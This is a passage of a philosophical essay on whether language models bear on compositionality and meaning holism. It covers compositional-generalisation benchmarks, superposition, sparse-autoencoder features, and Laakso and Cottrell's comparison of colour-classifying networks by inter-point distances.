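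But the standard is very low, so we learn almost nothing about a transformer by calling it compositional in this sense. A lookup table that pairs "pet fish" with the meaning of "umbrella", "pet dog" with the meaning of "seventeen", and so on at random would meet it. As long as no two words have the same meaning, the meaning the table gives each phrase is a function of the meanings of its parts. Only a case like that of Ruth and Omar, where the same parts in the same structure give different results, could violate the definition, and one can usually remove such a case by adding something to the parts or to the inputs.

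The claim becomes substantial when it predicts what a system will do with new combinations. Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, notes that scholars have long disputed whether compositionality has empirical content, and proposes training a model on some of a language's sentences and testing whether it also handles others that use the same words and rules. The lookup table would fail because it has no entry for a new pair. Duneau separately asks whether the model's internal structure follows the grammar, with a component for each word that a researcher can study alone. A model can behave compositionally without such components.

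Duneau tested small, purpose-built networks and quantum-circuit models on simple stories. The test is harder to run on a large language model, because its training text already contains most ordinary phrases. Other researchers have therefore looked at inferences that depend on how a phrase is put together, or phrases too unusual to have appeared in that text.

### Red cars, small elephants and turncoats

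Dhar and colleagues ran three tests on twelve models with two to fourteen billion weights each. They used a base model, a version of it fine-tuned to follow instructions, and a larger model from each of four families.

- One test asks whether a sentence still holds when an adjective disappears. "The runner set a new record" entails "The runner set a record", but "The alleged thief was arrested" does not entail "The thief was arrested".
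- Another asks whether an adjective carries over to a wider category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.
- The third uses 45 sets of words such as "coat", "trenchcoat" and "turncoat", and asks which of the longer words is closer in meaning to the short one.

The results on the first test, with 100 as the best possible score, were erratic:

| Family | Base model | Instruction-tuned | Larger model |
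|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 78.0 | 18.0 | 78.5 |
| CodeLlama | 78.5 | 75.4 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 77.6 | 20.9 | 12.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 78.5 | 29.6 | 59.8 |

Even the high scores may not reflect much understanding. Three models scored exactly 78.49, probably because they gave the same answer to nearly every question. A score of 18 is well below what random guessing would earn, so the low scores may reflect how the models responded to the format more than what they could infer.

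On the test with red cars and small elephants, no model scored above 42.7, and five of the twelve scored exactly 33.33. A model gets 33.33 if it gives the same answer every time and the two possible answers are equally common, because the scoring method averages 2/3 for that answer and 0 for the other. On the test with coats, where guessing would give 50%, accuracy ranged from 45% to 96%.

Dhar and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict the right answers to the first two tests from the models' activations, and it did better than chance across models and layers. They conclude that the models reliably encode compositional information but do not consistently use it in their answers. The evidence for the encoding is weaker than this suggests, because a classifier can succeed by learning that "alleged" and "red" are different kinds of adjective, even if the model hasn't built the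 phrase's meaning from its words. The researchers say that their method doesn't reveal whether the model uses the information it contains. The models are also small and date from 2023 and 2024, so their poor scores are weak evidence about the best current systems.

### Amber's parent's friend

*Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (Bart Evelo, Meaghan Fowlie and Denis Paperno, 2026) avoids the problem of familiar phrases by using small invented worlds. It describes six people and the relations between them (friend, enemy, parent and child), then asks about phrases such as "Amber's parent's friend". No stored fact about parents' friends can help, so the answer depends on the parts, their order and the description of the world.

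In one version of the task, the answer is a person, such as Felicia. In the other, it is a formula that shows the structure of the phrase, friend(parent(amber)). Half of the questions use arbitrary letters in place of the names and relations, so the formula might be x(k(h)). The researchers gave 1,280 questions to each of five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, and eight to each of the 32 people whose answers they analysed. The phrases given to people all had two relations, while those given to the models had up to five.

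| | Naming the person | Writing the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 79.8% | 95.0% |
| People | 82.8% | 71.1% |

The formula is easy for a model when it uses English words, since the model then has to do little more than rearrange the phrase. The models did worst on the version that asked for a person and used arbitrary letters. They got 66.1% of those questions right, compared with about 17% for guessing among six people. This is good evidence that they can combine parts they have never encountered together.

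Accuracy fell as the phrases grew, from 93.0% with two relations to 82.4% with five. A rough calculation suggests that the drop comes from occasional errors at each step rather than a failure to compose. A model that gets each step right 96.4% of the time would get two steps right 93% of the time and five steps right 83% of the time. A person who understood the phrases but sometimes misread a line would show the same pattern. These figures are averages, though, and the models differed. On the longest phrases, accuracy was 76.9% for Qwen2.5-32B and 89.1% for a version of it trained to reason step by step.

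Evelo and colleagues suggest that the models struggle to identify people because they learn from text alone, without contact with the things words refer to. That may be part of the reason, but the gain from training in reasoning suggests that the weakness is not built into this kind of network. The study used one prompt format, with a worked example, and models from 2024 and 2025.

### Do language models count against compositionality?

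Arai and Tsugawa think language models give us reason to doubt strict compositionality. They call the models quasi-compositional and connect this with Brandom's warning against treating languages as more compositional than they are.

Part of their case is about arithmetic with word vectors. In older systems that gave each word a single vector, "king" plus "woman" came out close to "queen" plus "man", which looked like a sign of compositionality. Since a transformer's vectors for a word vary with context, Arai and Tsugawa conclude that simple addition can't describe how the transformer combines meanings. They are probably right about addition, but a network can combine vectors in many other ways.

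Arai and Tsugawa say that Fodor and Lepore's objection depends on the analytic/synthetic distinction and loses much of its force if the distinction fails. Their main argument combines Quine's attack on the distinction with the fact that a model learns "All bachelors are unmarried" and "Brown cows are dangerous" by the same process.

This seems to get the objection backwards. Fodor and Lepore argue that people who *reject* the distinction have to choose between compositionality and inferential role semantics. If models have no such distinction, an inferentialist about models has to make that choice. Arai and Tsugawa in effect weaken compositionality, which is consistent, but they then need to explain how a partly compositional system handles new phrases. Fodor and Lepore raised this problem for people who think analyticity comes in degrees, and doubted that it makes sense to say that a speaker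 "sort of" understands a new sentence.

The shared training process also doesn't imply that a trained model treats the two sentences alike. The model might infer "unmarried" from "tall bachelor", "rich bachelor" and every other kind of bachelor, but stop inferring "dangerous" from "brown cow" when the prompt mentions a gentle herd. An experimenter could test this by varying the prompts, and the result would be better evidence about the distinction than how the model learned.

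In experiments so far, models usually work out the answer when it depends only on the parts of a phrase, as with Amber's parent's friend, even with arbitrary letters. When a phrase is familiar, as "pet fish" is, a model can also draw on what its weights store about pet fish. People presumably do both. An atomist would call the stored information knowledge about fish and a holist would call it part of the meaning, and so far nothing in the models' behaviour favours either description.

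## Features spread over many neurons: why distributed representation is not meaning holism

A language model's weights encode the information that pet fish are small, but rarely in a dedicated weight or neuron, which is a unit of the network whose activity on a given input is one number. Networks generally rely on distributed representation, in which each item involves many units and each unit helps to represent many items. Some writers call this holistic, but it doesn't make neural networks examples of meaning holism. Distributed representation is about how a system encodes an item, and meaning holism is about what makes the item mean what it does, so either can be true without the other.

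### Three animals in two neurons

Suppose that a small network looks at pictures and represents three animals with two neurons:

| Animal in the picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| cat | −0.97 | 0.26 |
| fish | 0.26 | −0.97 |

Both neurons respond to all three animals, so neither stands for dogs. The next layer can still tell the animals apart. To get a score for "dog", it multiplies the two activities by the numbers in the dog row and adds the results. The dog pattern scores about 1, and the cat and fish patterns score about −0.5 each. If the layer replaces negative scores with 0, only the dog pattern has a nonzero score for "dog". The scores for "cat" and "fish" work the same way.

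This describes the code, but it doesn't explain why the pattern (0.71, 0.71) means *dog*. An atomist might say that it means *dog* because dogs cause it. A holist might say that it means *dog* because of everything the rest of the network does with it, such as moving on to "has fur" and ruling out "fish", together with everything the network does with those. Both explanations are available for these two neurons, and both are equally available for a network with three neurons, one for each animal:

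| | Atomistic | Holistic |
|---|---|---|
| **Distributed** | Two neurons. (0.71, 0.71) means *dog* because dogs cause it. | Two neurons. (0.71, 0.71) means *dog* because of its links to all the other patterns. |
| **One unit per item** | Three neurons. The dog neuron means *dog* because dogs make it fire. | Three neurons. The dog neuron means *dog* because of its links to all the other neurons. |

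Suppose an engineer deletes a network's fish pattern and everything connected with it. An atomist will say that the dog pattern still means *dog*. A strict holist will say that its meaning has changed, because it no longer rules out fish. They would disagree in the same way if the network had one neuron per animal instead of patterns spread over many neurons.

Now suppose the engineer keeps the fish but replaces the two neurons with three, and adjusts the next layer to match. As long as each picture shows only one animal, the same pictures lead to the same scores and the same conclusions. Dogs still cause the dog signal, and the signal still has the same role, so neither theory gives us a reason to think that a meaning has changed. Something similar may hold for real models. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) cites an argument by Nelson Elhage and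 colleagues that for any network whose neurons each represent several features, we can conceive of a larger one that computes the same function with a neuron for each feature.

With distributed coding, a change to one representation can still affect others. A weight that feeds neuron 1 affects the patterns for dogs, cats and fish, so training the network on new pictures of fish may disturb how it handles pictures of dogs. Experiments can test whether this happens and how far it goes. Whether the disturbance would change what the dog pattern means depends on the theory of meaning.

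### "Stored holistically"

*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) is an early source of the confusion. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* calls its argument the most widely debated one from connectionism (the use of neural networks to model the mind) to eliminativism (the view that beliefs do not exist).

Ramsey and colleagues start from the everyday idea that people can gain or lose beliefs one at a time. Henry, for example, might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Individual beliefs can also be active or idle. Inspector Clouseau might use his belief that the village hotel is closed, or his belief that the morning train isn't running, to conclude that the butler is lying, and we assume there is a fact about which belief he used.

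They then trained a tiny network, Network A, to judge sixteen sentences as true or false, including "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have gills". It had 16 input units, a middle layer of four hidden units, and one output unit. Each sentence was encoded as a string of sixteen 0s and 1s, eight for the animal and eight for the property. The network also correctly judged "Cats have legs", which it had not been trained on.

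When Ramsey and colleagues' network evaluates "Dogs have fur", eight input units switch on and send signals through 32 weights to the hidden units, which send signals through four more to the output. Of those 36 weights, 28 also carry signals for "Cats have fur". They describe the information as "stored holistically and distributed throughout the network", and conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network used one stored sentence or another on a given occasion. They argue that if human memory works like this, which they don't claim, it contains nothing we could identify with a belief.

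"Holistically" here describes storage, and the rest of Ramsey and colleagues' argument is hard to reconcile with meaning holism. They trained another network, Network B, on Network A's sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed in many places, yet they say that both networks represent the information that dogs have fur. A holist who accepts the total change thesis would have to deny this, because Network B accepts a sentence that Network A does not. They also allow that beliefs might depend on one another for their content and still be stored separately. They point out that nobody could believe that the keys are in the refrigerator without knowing something about keys and refrigerators, but that this belief could still have its own place in memory.

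Other writers have moved from distributed representation to meaning holism. Corbí (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, summarises the argument as claiming that connectionist states are "holistically individuated". To individuate a state is to specify what makes it that state and not another, so a reader could easily take this as a claim about content. Corbí then defends a point that does concern content, arguing that everyday psychology already accepts a moderate holism about beliefs, which is compatible with their being separate to some degree.

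### Context, vectors and holism

Recent writing on language models also links holism to context dependence. *Noosemia* (De Santis and Rizzi, 2025), a paper about why people attribute minds to chatbots, describes meaning holism as the idea that meaning is "inherently distributed and context-dependent", and uses this idea to explain how tokens get their meaning from their relations to one another inside a model.

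Context-dependence is distinct from both distributed coding and holism. An atomist can accept that a transformer's vector for "bank" varies with the sentence, and say that the word has two meanings and the surrounding words show which one applies. Holism is the claim that a word's meaning depends on the rest of the language, nearly all of which is absent from any given prompt. Conversely, a distributional theory of meaning is holistic but not context-dependent, since its table of word counts gives "dog" the same row in every sentence.

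The terminology is confusing. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses "distributed representation" as another name for an embedding, so any token represented by a vector counts as distributed. By that standard, a network with one neuron for each of three animals also has distributed representations, because it represents a dog as the vector (1, 0, 0), even though only one neuron is active. The similar term "distributional" refers to where words occur in text.

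### Superposition

The two-neuron network is an example of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Two neurons allow only two directions at right angles, so the directions for three animals must overlap. The neurons are therefore polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things.

The drawback is that the patterns interfere with each other. If a picture shows a dog and a cat, their patterns add up to (−0.26, 0.97). The next layer then gives "dog" and "cat" 0.5 each and "fish" 0, so it identifies the right animals at half strength. If a picture shows all three, the patterns cancel to (0, 0) and the network detects nothing. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once. This is usually true of text, where most sentences have nothing to do with salt, roofs or the Golden Gate Bridge. A real model also has thousands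 of dimensions, so it has room for a great many directions that are nearly at right angles and interfere only slightly.

Superposition makes a model hard to interpret, because inspecting neurons one by one does not reveal the features. To find them, researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the model's activations.

1. Researchers run the language model on a large body of text and record the activation x at one layer for every token.
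2. An encoder turns x into a list f, usually much longer than x, by computing f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc). The function σ leaves no negative entries and sets most of the others to 0.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild x from the list by computing x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. Each entry in f has its own direction, a column of W_dec, and the decoder adds up these directions in the proportions that f gives.
4. Training adjusts both parts to reduce ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f). The first term measures the error in rebuilding x. S(f) is a penalty for using many or large entries, and λ sets its weight.
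5. Researchers look at the text that makes a given entry high and give it a label, often by asking another language model to suggest one.

Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy its input. The penalty often leads it to learn a list in which each entry corresponds to something recognisable. For the three animals, a good autoencoder would have an entry for each. Its encoder would turn (0.71, 0.71) into (1, 0, 0), and its decoder would turn that back into (0.71, 0.71).

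The features can also affect what a model does. Grindrod describes a case in which researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, Anthropic's language model. When they pushed the model's activation far along that feature's direction, the model talked only about the bridge and identified itself as the bridge.

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their argument would be "seriously undermined" if someone found a hidden code in which a network stored its sentences separately. Researchers using sparse autoencoders have found something like this, but mostly for items such as salt and bridges, not for whole sentences. The features are also active only while a model processes a relevant input. Ramsey and colleagues had already objected to a similar proposal on the grounds that people have beliefs even when they are not using them.

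Finding such features would not settle the dispute about holism either. An entry for salt is one unit for one item, so it belongs in the bottom row of the four-way table, with both columns still open. Even the feature labels are based on both the text that activates a feature, which is the kind of evidence an atomist would look for, and the words the feature makes more likely to come next, which are part of its role.

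### Do features make up the meanings of words?

In earlier work with James Porter and Nat Hansen, Grindrod argued that language models represent a word's meaning by its closeness to other words, which is a form of holism. On an alternative account based on features, "king" may get its meaning by combining *masculine*, *royal*, *leader* and *head of family*, each to some degree. Context could then add and remove features. In Grindrod's example, "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the vector for "lion" might lose *ferocious* and gain *cuddly*.

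Grindrod calls this the feature composition view and compares it to a theory that Jerrold Katz and Fodor proposed in 1963, in which word meanings consist of basic meanings. The view is compatible with holism, since every word might bear some relation to every feature. But its defenders have usually assumed that it isn't holistic, and that "breakfast", for example, has nothing to do with the feature *man*.

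One argument for the view is that the features must be parts of the model's activation, because adding them up reproduces it. Grindrod answers with an analogy. If you printed every English word on its own sheet and cut each sheet into ten vertical strips, many strips would be identical, and you could reassemble many words from a shared stock of them. The strips would be parts of the printed words, but not of their meanings.

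Fodor later turned against theories of this kind, and Grindrod considers how Fodor's objections apply here. The first is that philosophers have found few good definitions beyond "bachelor" and "vixen", but they looked for parts that a meaning either has or lacks, and features come in degrees. The second is that there is little evidence that children learn basic meanings first and then combine them, but features found in huge amounts of real language are evidence of a different kind. Grindrod leaves a third objection open. If *red* consists of *colour* and another part, that part should be a possible meaning on its own, yet it's hard to see how anything could have it without being coloured. The fact that features come in degrees adds to the problem, since it is unclear what a king with half as much *royal* would be.

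The main case against the view comes from examining features. Grindrod takes the word "growing" in the phrase "growing grim", near the start of *Moby-Dick*, and uses a public tool to see which features a one-layer model activates for it. Only four are strong enough to register. The table gives each one's strength as a percentage of its maximum.

| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| forms of "grow" | 45.44 |
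| words predicting "me", "myself" or "I" | 15.02 |
| words ending in "-ing" | 12.43 |
| physical verbs, often involving body parts | 8.29 |

These features describe the role of "growing" in the sentence. But the first is close to the word itself, and the others leave little of its meaning unexplained. Grindrod chose this example because it was unusually clean, and more features are active in most cases.

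Grindrod also randomly sampled 25 features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They included features for references to salt, roofing materials, air conditioning, sports injuries, video compression standards and the "namespace" keyword in computer code. None looks like a building block for the meanings of other words. Larger autoencoders produce even more specific features. The largest that Grindrod mentions has 34 million features, far more than the number of words in English, so its features need not be basic.

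The penalty on active entries also distorts what the autoencoder learns. In feature absorption, a general feature stops activating on a case that a more specific feature covers. An autoencoder with a feature for the name "Lily" can use one fewer active entry by learning *women's names except "Lily"* in place of *women's names*. In feature composition, an autoencoder that could represent a blue square with *blue* and *square* learns a single feature for blue squares, because this uses one active entry instead of two. In both cases, the penalty favors features other than the ones a theory of meaning needs.

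A newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, reduces both problems. It trains nested groups of features, and the smallest group has to work both alone and with the others, which pushes its features to be more general. But when Grindrod sampled five features from the most general group of one such autoencoder, also trained on Gemma, the sample included features for forms of the verb "to be", database operations and error handling in a particular method of running code.

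### How much the samples can show

The samples are good evidence that most features are not basic meanings, but weaker evidence that none are. If 300 of the 16,384 features in each Gemma autoencoder were basic, a random sample of 25 would miss all of them about 63% of the time. The Matryoshka sample is better evidence, because it was drawn from where basic features should be, but it includes only five features from the most general group. The labels are also crude, since a language model wrote them, and Grindrod thinks at least one label for "growing" is inaccurate.

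Grindrod says the method in a sense suggests atomism, because it produces a flat list of features with little information about how they are related. But a list can omit relations that meaning depends on. A holist could use a dictionary that gave each word a number, even though it would also be flat.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence against basic features in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made up of features that do not divide further. One of their two experiments used ten autoencoders on two language models. Eight of these were trained on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and ranged from 768 features to 98,304. Grindrod mentions the result but does not rely on it, and mistakenly describes it as based on just two autoencoders.

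In that experiment, Leask and colleagues moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If a transferred feature helps the smaller autoencoder rebuild the model's activations, it carries information the smaller one lacked. Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in an autoencoder half its size. The smaller autoencoders were therefore incomplete.

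In the other experiment, Leask and colleagues tested whether the features of a large autoencoder divide further. They trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 features, to reconstruct the 49,152 directions that the first had learned. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. To check that such breakdowns made sense, they gave a language model descriptions of the parts and asked it to pick the original feature from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. However, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions.

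This gives the feature composition view little support. *Scientist* and *German* look like parts of our idea of Einstein, but a capital E is not part of it. And if the breakdown depends on how many features the researcher allows, it doesn't show which parts the meaning really has. Leask and colleagues leave open whether some other method could find a canonical set of features.

### Features in a network of meanings

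Grindrod concludes that features are meaningful items on the same level as words, not parts of word meanings. Similar features lie close together, as similar words do, so features and words could all belong to one network in which closeness represents similarity of meaning. Holism would then be compatible with the existence of features.

Grindrod sees one difficulty with counting the features. A feature is a direction, and between any two directions there is another, so if every direction counts as a feature, the network has infinitely many members. Grindrod replies that meanings do not seem to fill the space. We shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between *salt* and *air conditioning*, or between *Helen Keller* and *Jane Goodall*, whose features lie close together in one large autoencoder.

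A network of neighbours needs items with gaps between them, which countability doesn't guarantee. There are only countably many fractions between 0 and 1, but none of them has a nearest neighbour, because there is always another fraction in between. Grindrod's examples are about gaps, and they work well for people and household objects but less well for colours, since the shades between red and orange are meaningful. Grindrod allows that some meanings are continuous, such as the threshold for "tall". Researchers could test for gaps between meanings by pushing a model's activation to a point halfway between two features and seeing whether its output changes in a way that makes sense.

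The results of Leask and colleagues raise a harder problem. Even with clear gaps, the list of features depends on the size of the autoencoder. A small one might have *blue* and *square*, while a larger one has *blue square* and *blue circle* but no *blue*. "Sky" would then have different neighbours in the two networks, although the language model was the same. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size that suits the task, which is sensible for engineers, but it would be odd if what "sky" means in a model depended on a researcher's choice of tool.

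A holist can avoid this by building the network from words alone, since a vocabulary is finite and doesn't depend on an autoencoder. That protects the earlier argument about closeness between words, but it leaves features out of the network. Using words also makes it easier to compare two models, because the word "sky" can serve as a common reference point for both, whereas someone has to decide which features from two separately trained autoencoders correspond.

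## Colour-classifying networks: similar meaning in place of same meaning

Many holists concede that Ruth and Omar never mean exactly the same thing by "dog", but hold that communication needs only similar meanings. Ruth and Omar agree on almost everything about dogs, so what they mean is similar enough for Omar to understand that his dog is in Ruth's garden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Gilbert Harman, Block, Brandom and Paul Churchland among the philosophers who have defended versions of this view. Fodor and Lepore (1999) reject it in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, arguing that nobody has a workable notion of similar meaning and that such a notion would be of little use anyway.

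### Counting shared inferences

The obvious way to measure the similarity is to count shared sentences, but the result depends on whether we count strings of letters or what they mean. Ruth accepts 1,000 sentences and Omar accepts 999 of them, so their strings overlap by 99.9%. But strings are a poor guide to meaning, since "chat" means a cat in French and a conversation in English. If we count what the strings mean, the overlap is 0%, because under the total change thesis "Dogs are animals" has one content for Ruth and another for Omar. A holist can get back to 99.9% only by assuming that Ruth and Omar mean the same by "animal", which they don't if holism is true. So the appeal to similar meaning looks circular, because similar roles share most of their inferences, and two people can share an inference only if they share its content.

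One way out is to bring in reference and count two beliefs as the same if they are true in the same circumstances. "Dogs are animals" is true in the same circumstances for Ruth and Omar, whatever else they associate with the words, so it counts as shared and the overlap is 99.9% again. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this as a use for theories like Block's, which give words both narrow and wide meanings. This removes the circle, but reference now seems to explain the phone call without similarity, since Omar needs only to know which dog Ruth is talking about. Fodor and Lepore also asked what holds the two kinds of meaning together, and why something couldn't have the narrow meaning of "water" and refer to the number four.

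Counting shared beliefs also gives the wrong result when people share few of them. In the Encyclopedia's example, someone who grew up in Omaha might have 5,000 beliefs about the city, and someone who has never visited might have five. Even if the native shares all five, they make up only 0.1% of the native's beliefs about Omaha, yet the two can discuss flights there without difficulty. A holist could reply that only beliefs relevant to the conversation count, such as that Omaha is a city with an airport, and the two may agree completely on those. This reply works less well for arguments, because the disputed belief is always relevant and never shared.

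### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that any two things are similar in some respect. For example, squirrels and prime numbers are similar in that people have written books about both. Calling two things similar therefore tells us very little unless we specify how they are similar.

Fodor and Lepore build on this by arguing that when two things are similar rather than identical, it can matter a great deal in what respect they are similar. Zircons are made to resemble diamonds, but a person who longs for a diamond does not long for a zircon. A landscape with a tiger in it may look very similar to the same landscape without one, and much of the point of having a mind is to notice such differences.

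They then go through the jobs that theories of meaning have traditionally done, and argue that similarity can't do any of them.

- A theory of meaning should tell us that "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. If the theory assigns to "is dead" a range of properties similar to being dead, the range may include lying in a coma on one's deathbed, and the theory gets the truth conditions wrong. Softening truth as well does not help. Dogs are similar to cats, but it isn't even roughly true that dogs are cats.
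- It should explain how phrases get their meanings, and for that "brown" has to mean the same in "brown dog" as in "brown cat".
- It should explain translation. A translator's rules are finite and the sentences are not, so the rules must work through the words, and this again requires the words to keep their meanings.
- It should explain action. A law like Block's, that people try to do what they think necessary for their goals, holds only if the goal in the desire is also the goal in the belief.

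These arguments work against a theory that gives up sameness of meaning everywhere, but a holist has to give it up only between speakers and between times. At any one moment, Ruth's "brown" can make the same contribution to "brown dog" and "brown cat", and her concept of a diamond can be the same in her wish for one and her belief about where to buy one. The holist needs similarity of meaning only to compare Ruth's meanings with Omar's, or with her own at another time.

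Translation remains a problem, because words with similar meanings can make sentences with very different meanings. Suppose that Ruth's "dead" applies only to the dead, while Omar's also applies to people in irreversible comas. The two meanings are similar, and Ruth and Omar will agree about almost everyone they discuss. But "Bury the dead" is sensible advice as Ruth uses the word and appalling as Omar uses it, because it would include burying people who are still alive.

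### Concepts as places in a space

Churchland's proposal, state-space semantics, measures similarity without counting beliefs. It treats a concept as a position or region in the space of a network's possible activation patterns. For example, *dog* was the point (0.71, 0.71) in the two-neuron network for animals. Concepts are similar if they lie close together. Churchland illustrated the idea with a three-dimensional space of faces, though he thought that people use at least twenty dimensions. If one dimension is nose width, faces with noses of similar width lie close together along it, and faces that are close along every dimension look alike.

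Fodor and Lepore replied in their 1992 book *Holism: A Shopper's Guide*, and restated their questions in 1999:

- **Which dimensions count?** If we replace the width of the nose with the weight of the face's owner, nearby points no longer look alike. We can place apples in a space of colours, but we could also place red in a space of fruits, and the geometry does not tell us which is right. If every concept gets a dimension of its own, the theory has nothing to say about how concepts are related. Restricting the dimensions to what the senses detect would solve the problem, but only by reviving an old and, they think, implausible empiricism.
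- **What gives a dimension its meaning?** To place *dog* high on a *furry* dimension is in effect to say that we infer "furry" from "dog". The meaning of "furry" must then come from somewhere else. If it comes from a causal link with furry things, why shouldn't "dog" get its meaning from a causal link with dogs?
- **How do we compare spaces with different dimensions?** You think that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara. I have never heard of Guadalajara, so my space has no dimension for nearness to it. Are our concepts of Nebraska similar? People may also weight the same dimensions differently, if, say, one thinks literacy matters for philosophers and the other thinks it matters for engineers.

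The last of these repeats the circularity charge. Two people's concepts are similar if they occupy similar positions in the same space, but the space is the same only if its dimensions mean the same for both. Fodor and Lepore called this "the old semantic identity problem back again".

### Rotating a space

Laakso and Cottrell (1998) offer an answer in *How Can I Know What You Think?*. They agree that in state-space semantics a representation's meaning depends on its relations to other representations. But they argue that we can compare two spaces without matching their dimensions, by comparing the distances between points in each.

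Suppose two networks each have two neurons and respond to three colours. I produced network B's points by rotating network A's points about 53 degrees, which takes each point (x, y) to (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y).

| Colour | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| red | (0.50, 0.00) | (0.30, 0.40) |
| yellow | (0.50, 0.25) | (0.10, 0.55) |
| blue | (1.00, 0.25) | (0.40, 0.95) |

All six coordinates have changed. In network A, neuron 1 has the same activity for red and yellow, and in network B it distinguishes them. Anyone who tried to interpret the neurons one by one would conclude that the networks represent colour differently. The distances, however, are the same:

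| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| red and yellow | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| yellow and blue | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| red and blue | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Shifting all the points by the same amount or reflecting the space would also leave the distances unchanged. The networks don't need the same number of neurons either, since the distance between two points is defined in a space of any dimension.

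Laakso and Cottrell turn this into a measurement:

1. Give both networks the same m samples and record the activation of each, x₁ to xₘ in one network and y₁ to yₘ in the other.
2. In each network, calculate the distance between every pair of activations, ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ and ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖. This gives two lists of m(m − 1)/2 numbers.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists.

The correlation is 1 for networks A and B. It would still be 1 if one network's distances were all twice as long, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

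This avoids the circle, because nobody has to decide whether a neuron, a dimension or a belief means the same in both networks. But the method does need a way to pair the points in one network with those in the other. Matching distances are not enough, since three towns 25, 50 and 56 kilometres apart would match the three colours almost perfectly. Laakso and Cottrell pair the points by the samples that produced them, so the comparison relies on a fact about the outside world, that both networks received the same red card, instead of on shared content.

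The same idea applies to language models. Grindrod and colleagues distinguish absolute instability, a change in a word's position in a model's embedding space, from differential instability, a change in its distances to other words. They argue that only differential instability could threaten communication. If a model's whole embedding space rotated, every embedding would change, but "dog" would still be as close to "cat" as before.

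### The colour experiment

Laakso and Cottrell tested their measure on small networks that sorted colours. They used instrument readings of the light from 627 colour samples, each red, yellow, green, blue or purple. Each network had one hidden layer and one output unit for each colour. It learned from 523 of the samples, and the researchers used the other 104 to decide when to stop training.

To imitate species with different sense organs, they gave the networks the samples in four codes:

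- The "real" code gave twelve readings, at different wavelengths, as decimals between 0 and 1.
- The binary code wrote each of the twelve readings as eight 0s and 1s, which made 96 inputs.
- The Gaussian code spread each reading over five units, and the units whose preferred value was nearest to the reading were the most active.
- The sequential code ignored the light altogether. It gave the sample's place in the list, from 001 to 627, as three digits. Since the list was in order of colour, starting with 115 reds and 120 yellows, the number still carried information about the answer.

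In the first experiment, the researchers trained five networks per code, all with three hidden units but different random starting weights. In the second, they dropped the binary and Gaussian codes, varied the number of hidden units from one to ten, and trained for less time. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. The table gives the correlations between distances for the rest.

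| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| *First experiment* | |
| Networks with the same code | above 0.87 |
| Networks with different codes (real, binary, Gaussian) | above 0.8 |
| Sequential networks with the others | somewhat lower |
| *Second experiment* | |
| Three to ten hidden units, real code | 0.934 on average |
| Three to ten hidden units, sequential code | 0.934 on average |
| Real networks with sequential networks | about 0.3 |

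The clearest result is that the number of hidden units made little difference, which answers the part of the challenge that concerns spaces of different dimension. The hidden layers were also not copying their inputs. In the second experiment, the average correlation between distances among hidden activations and distances among inputs was only 0.232 with the real code and 0.333 with the sequential one.

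The evidence about different sense organs is weaker. The real and Gaussian codes were nearly the same to begin with (their input distances had a correlation close to 1), and the binary code had a correlation of about 0.6 with each. Only the sequential code differed sharply from the others, and it produced the lowest agreement. Laakso and Cottrell think the figure of 0.3 is most likely due to the shorter training, and they may be right. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, describes the fuller version of the study, published in 2000, in which Laakso and Cottrell ranked the pairs of samples by distance and compared the rankings. Every comparison between networks with at least three hidden units gave a high score.

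All the networks also learned the same five labels, which may account for some of the agreement. If two networks each mapped all the red samples to one point, all the yellow samples to another, and so on, with the five points equally far apart (this takes at least four hidden units), every distance in each network would be either 0 or some fixed number, and the same pairs would have distance 0 in both. The correlation would be exactly 1, but it would show only that the networks put the samples into the same groups.

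However, networks trained on the same task can develop quite different arrangements, as in work by Dawson and colleagues that Shea mentions. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to many more networks and found that consistency depends on the subject. Networks that categorised colours developed consistent arrangements, which also matched human judgements about colour. In simple networks that recognised faces, the relations between categories could vary between networks and did not always match human judgements of which faces look alike. So colour may be an unusually favourable case.

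### Neurons and meanings

Churchland took up the experiment in 1998, while it was still unpublished, and called it a "decisive answer" to Fodor and Lepore. He also restated his theory. In a passage that Shea quotes, he says a point in activation space gets its content from its position relative to the other points that have content, and from its causal relations to stable features of the environment, so the axes no longer matter to its content.

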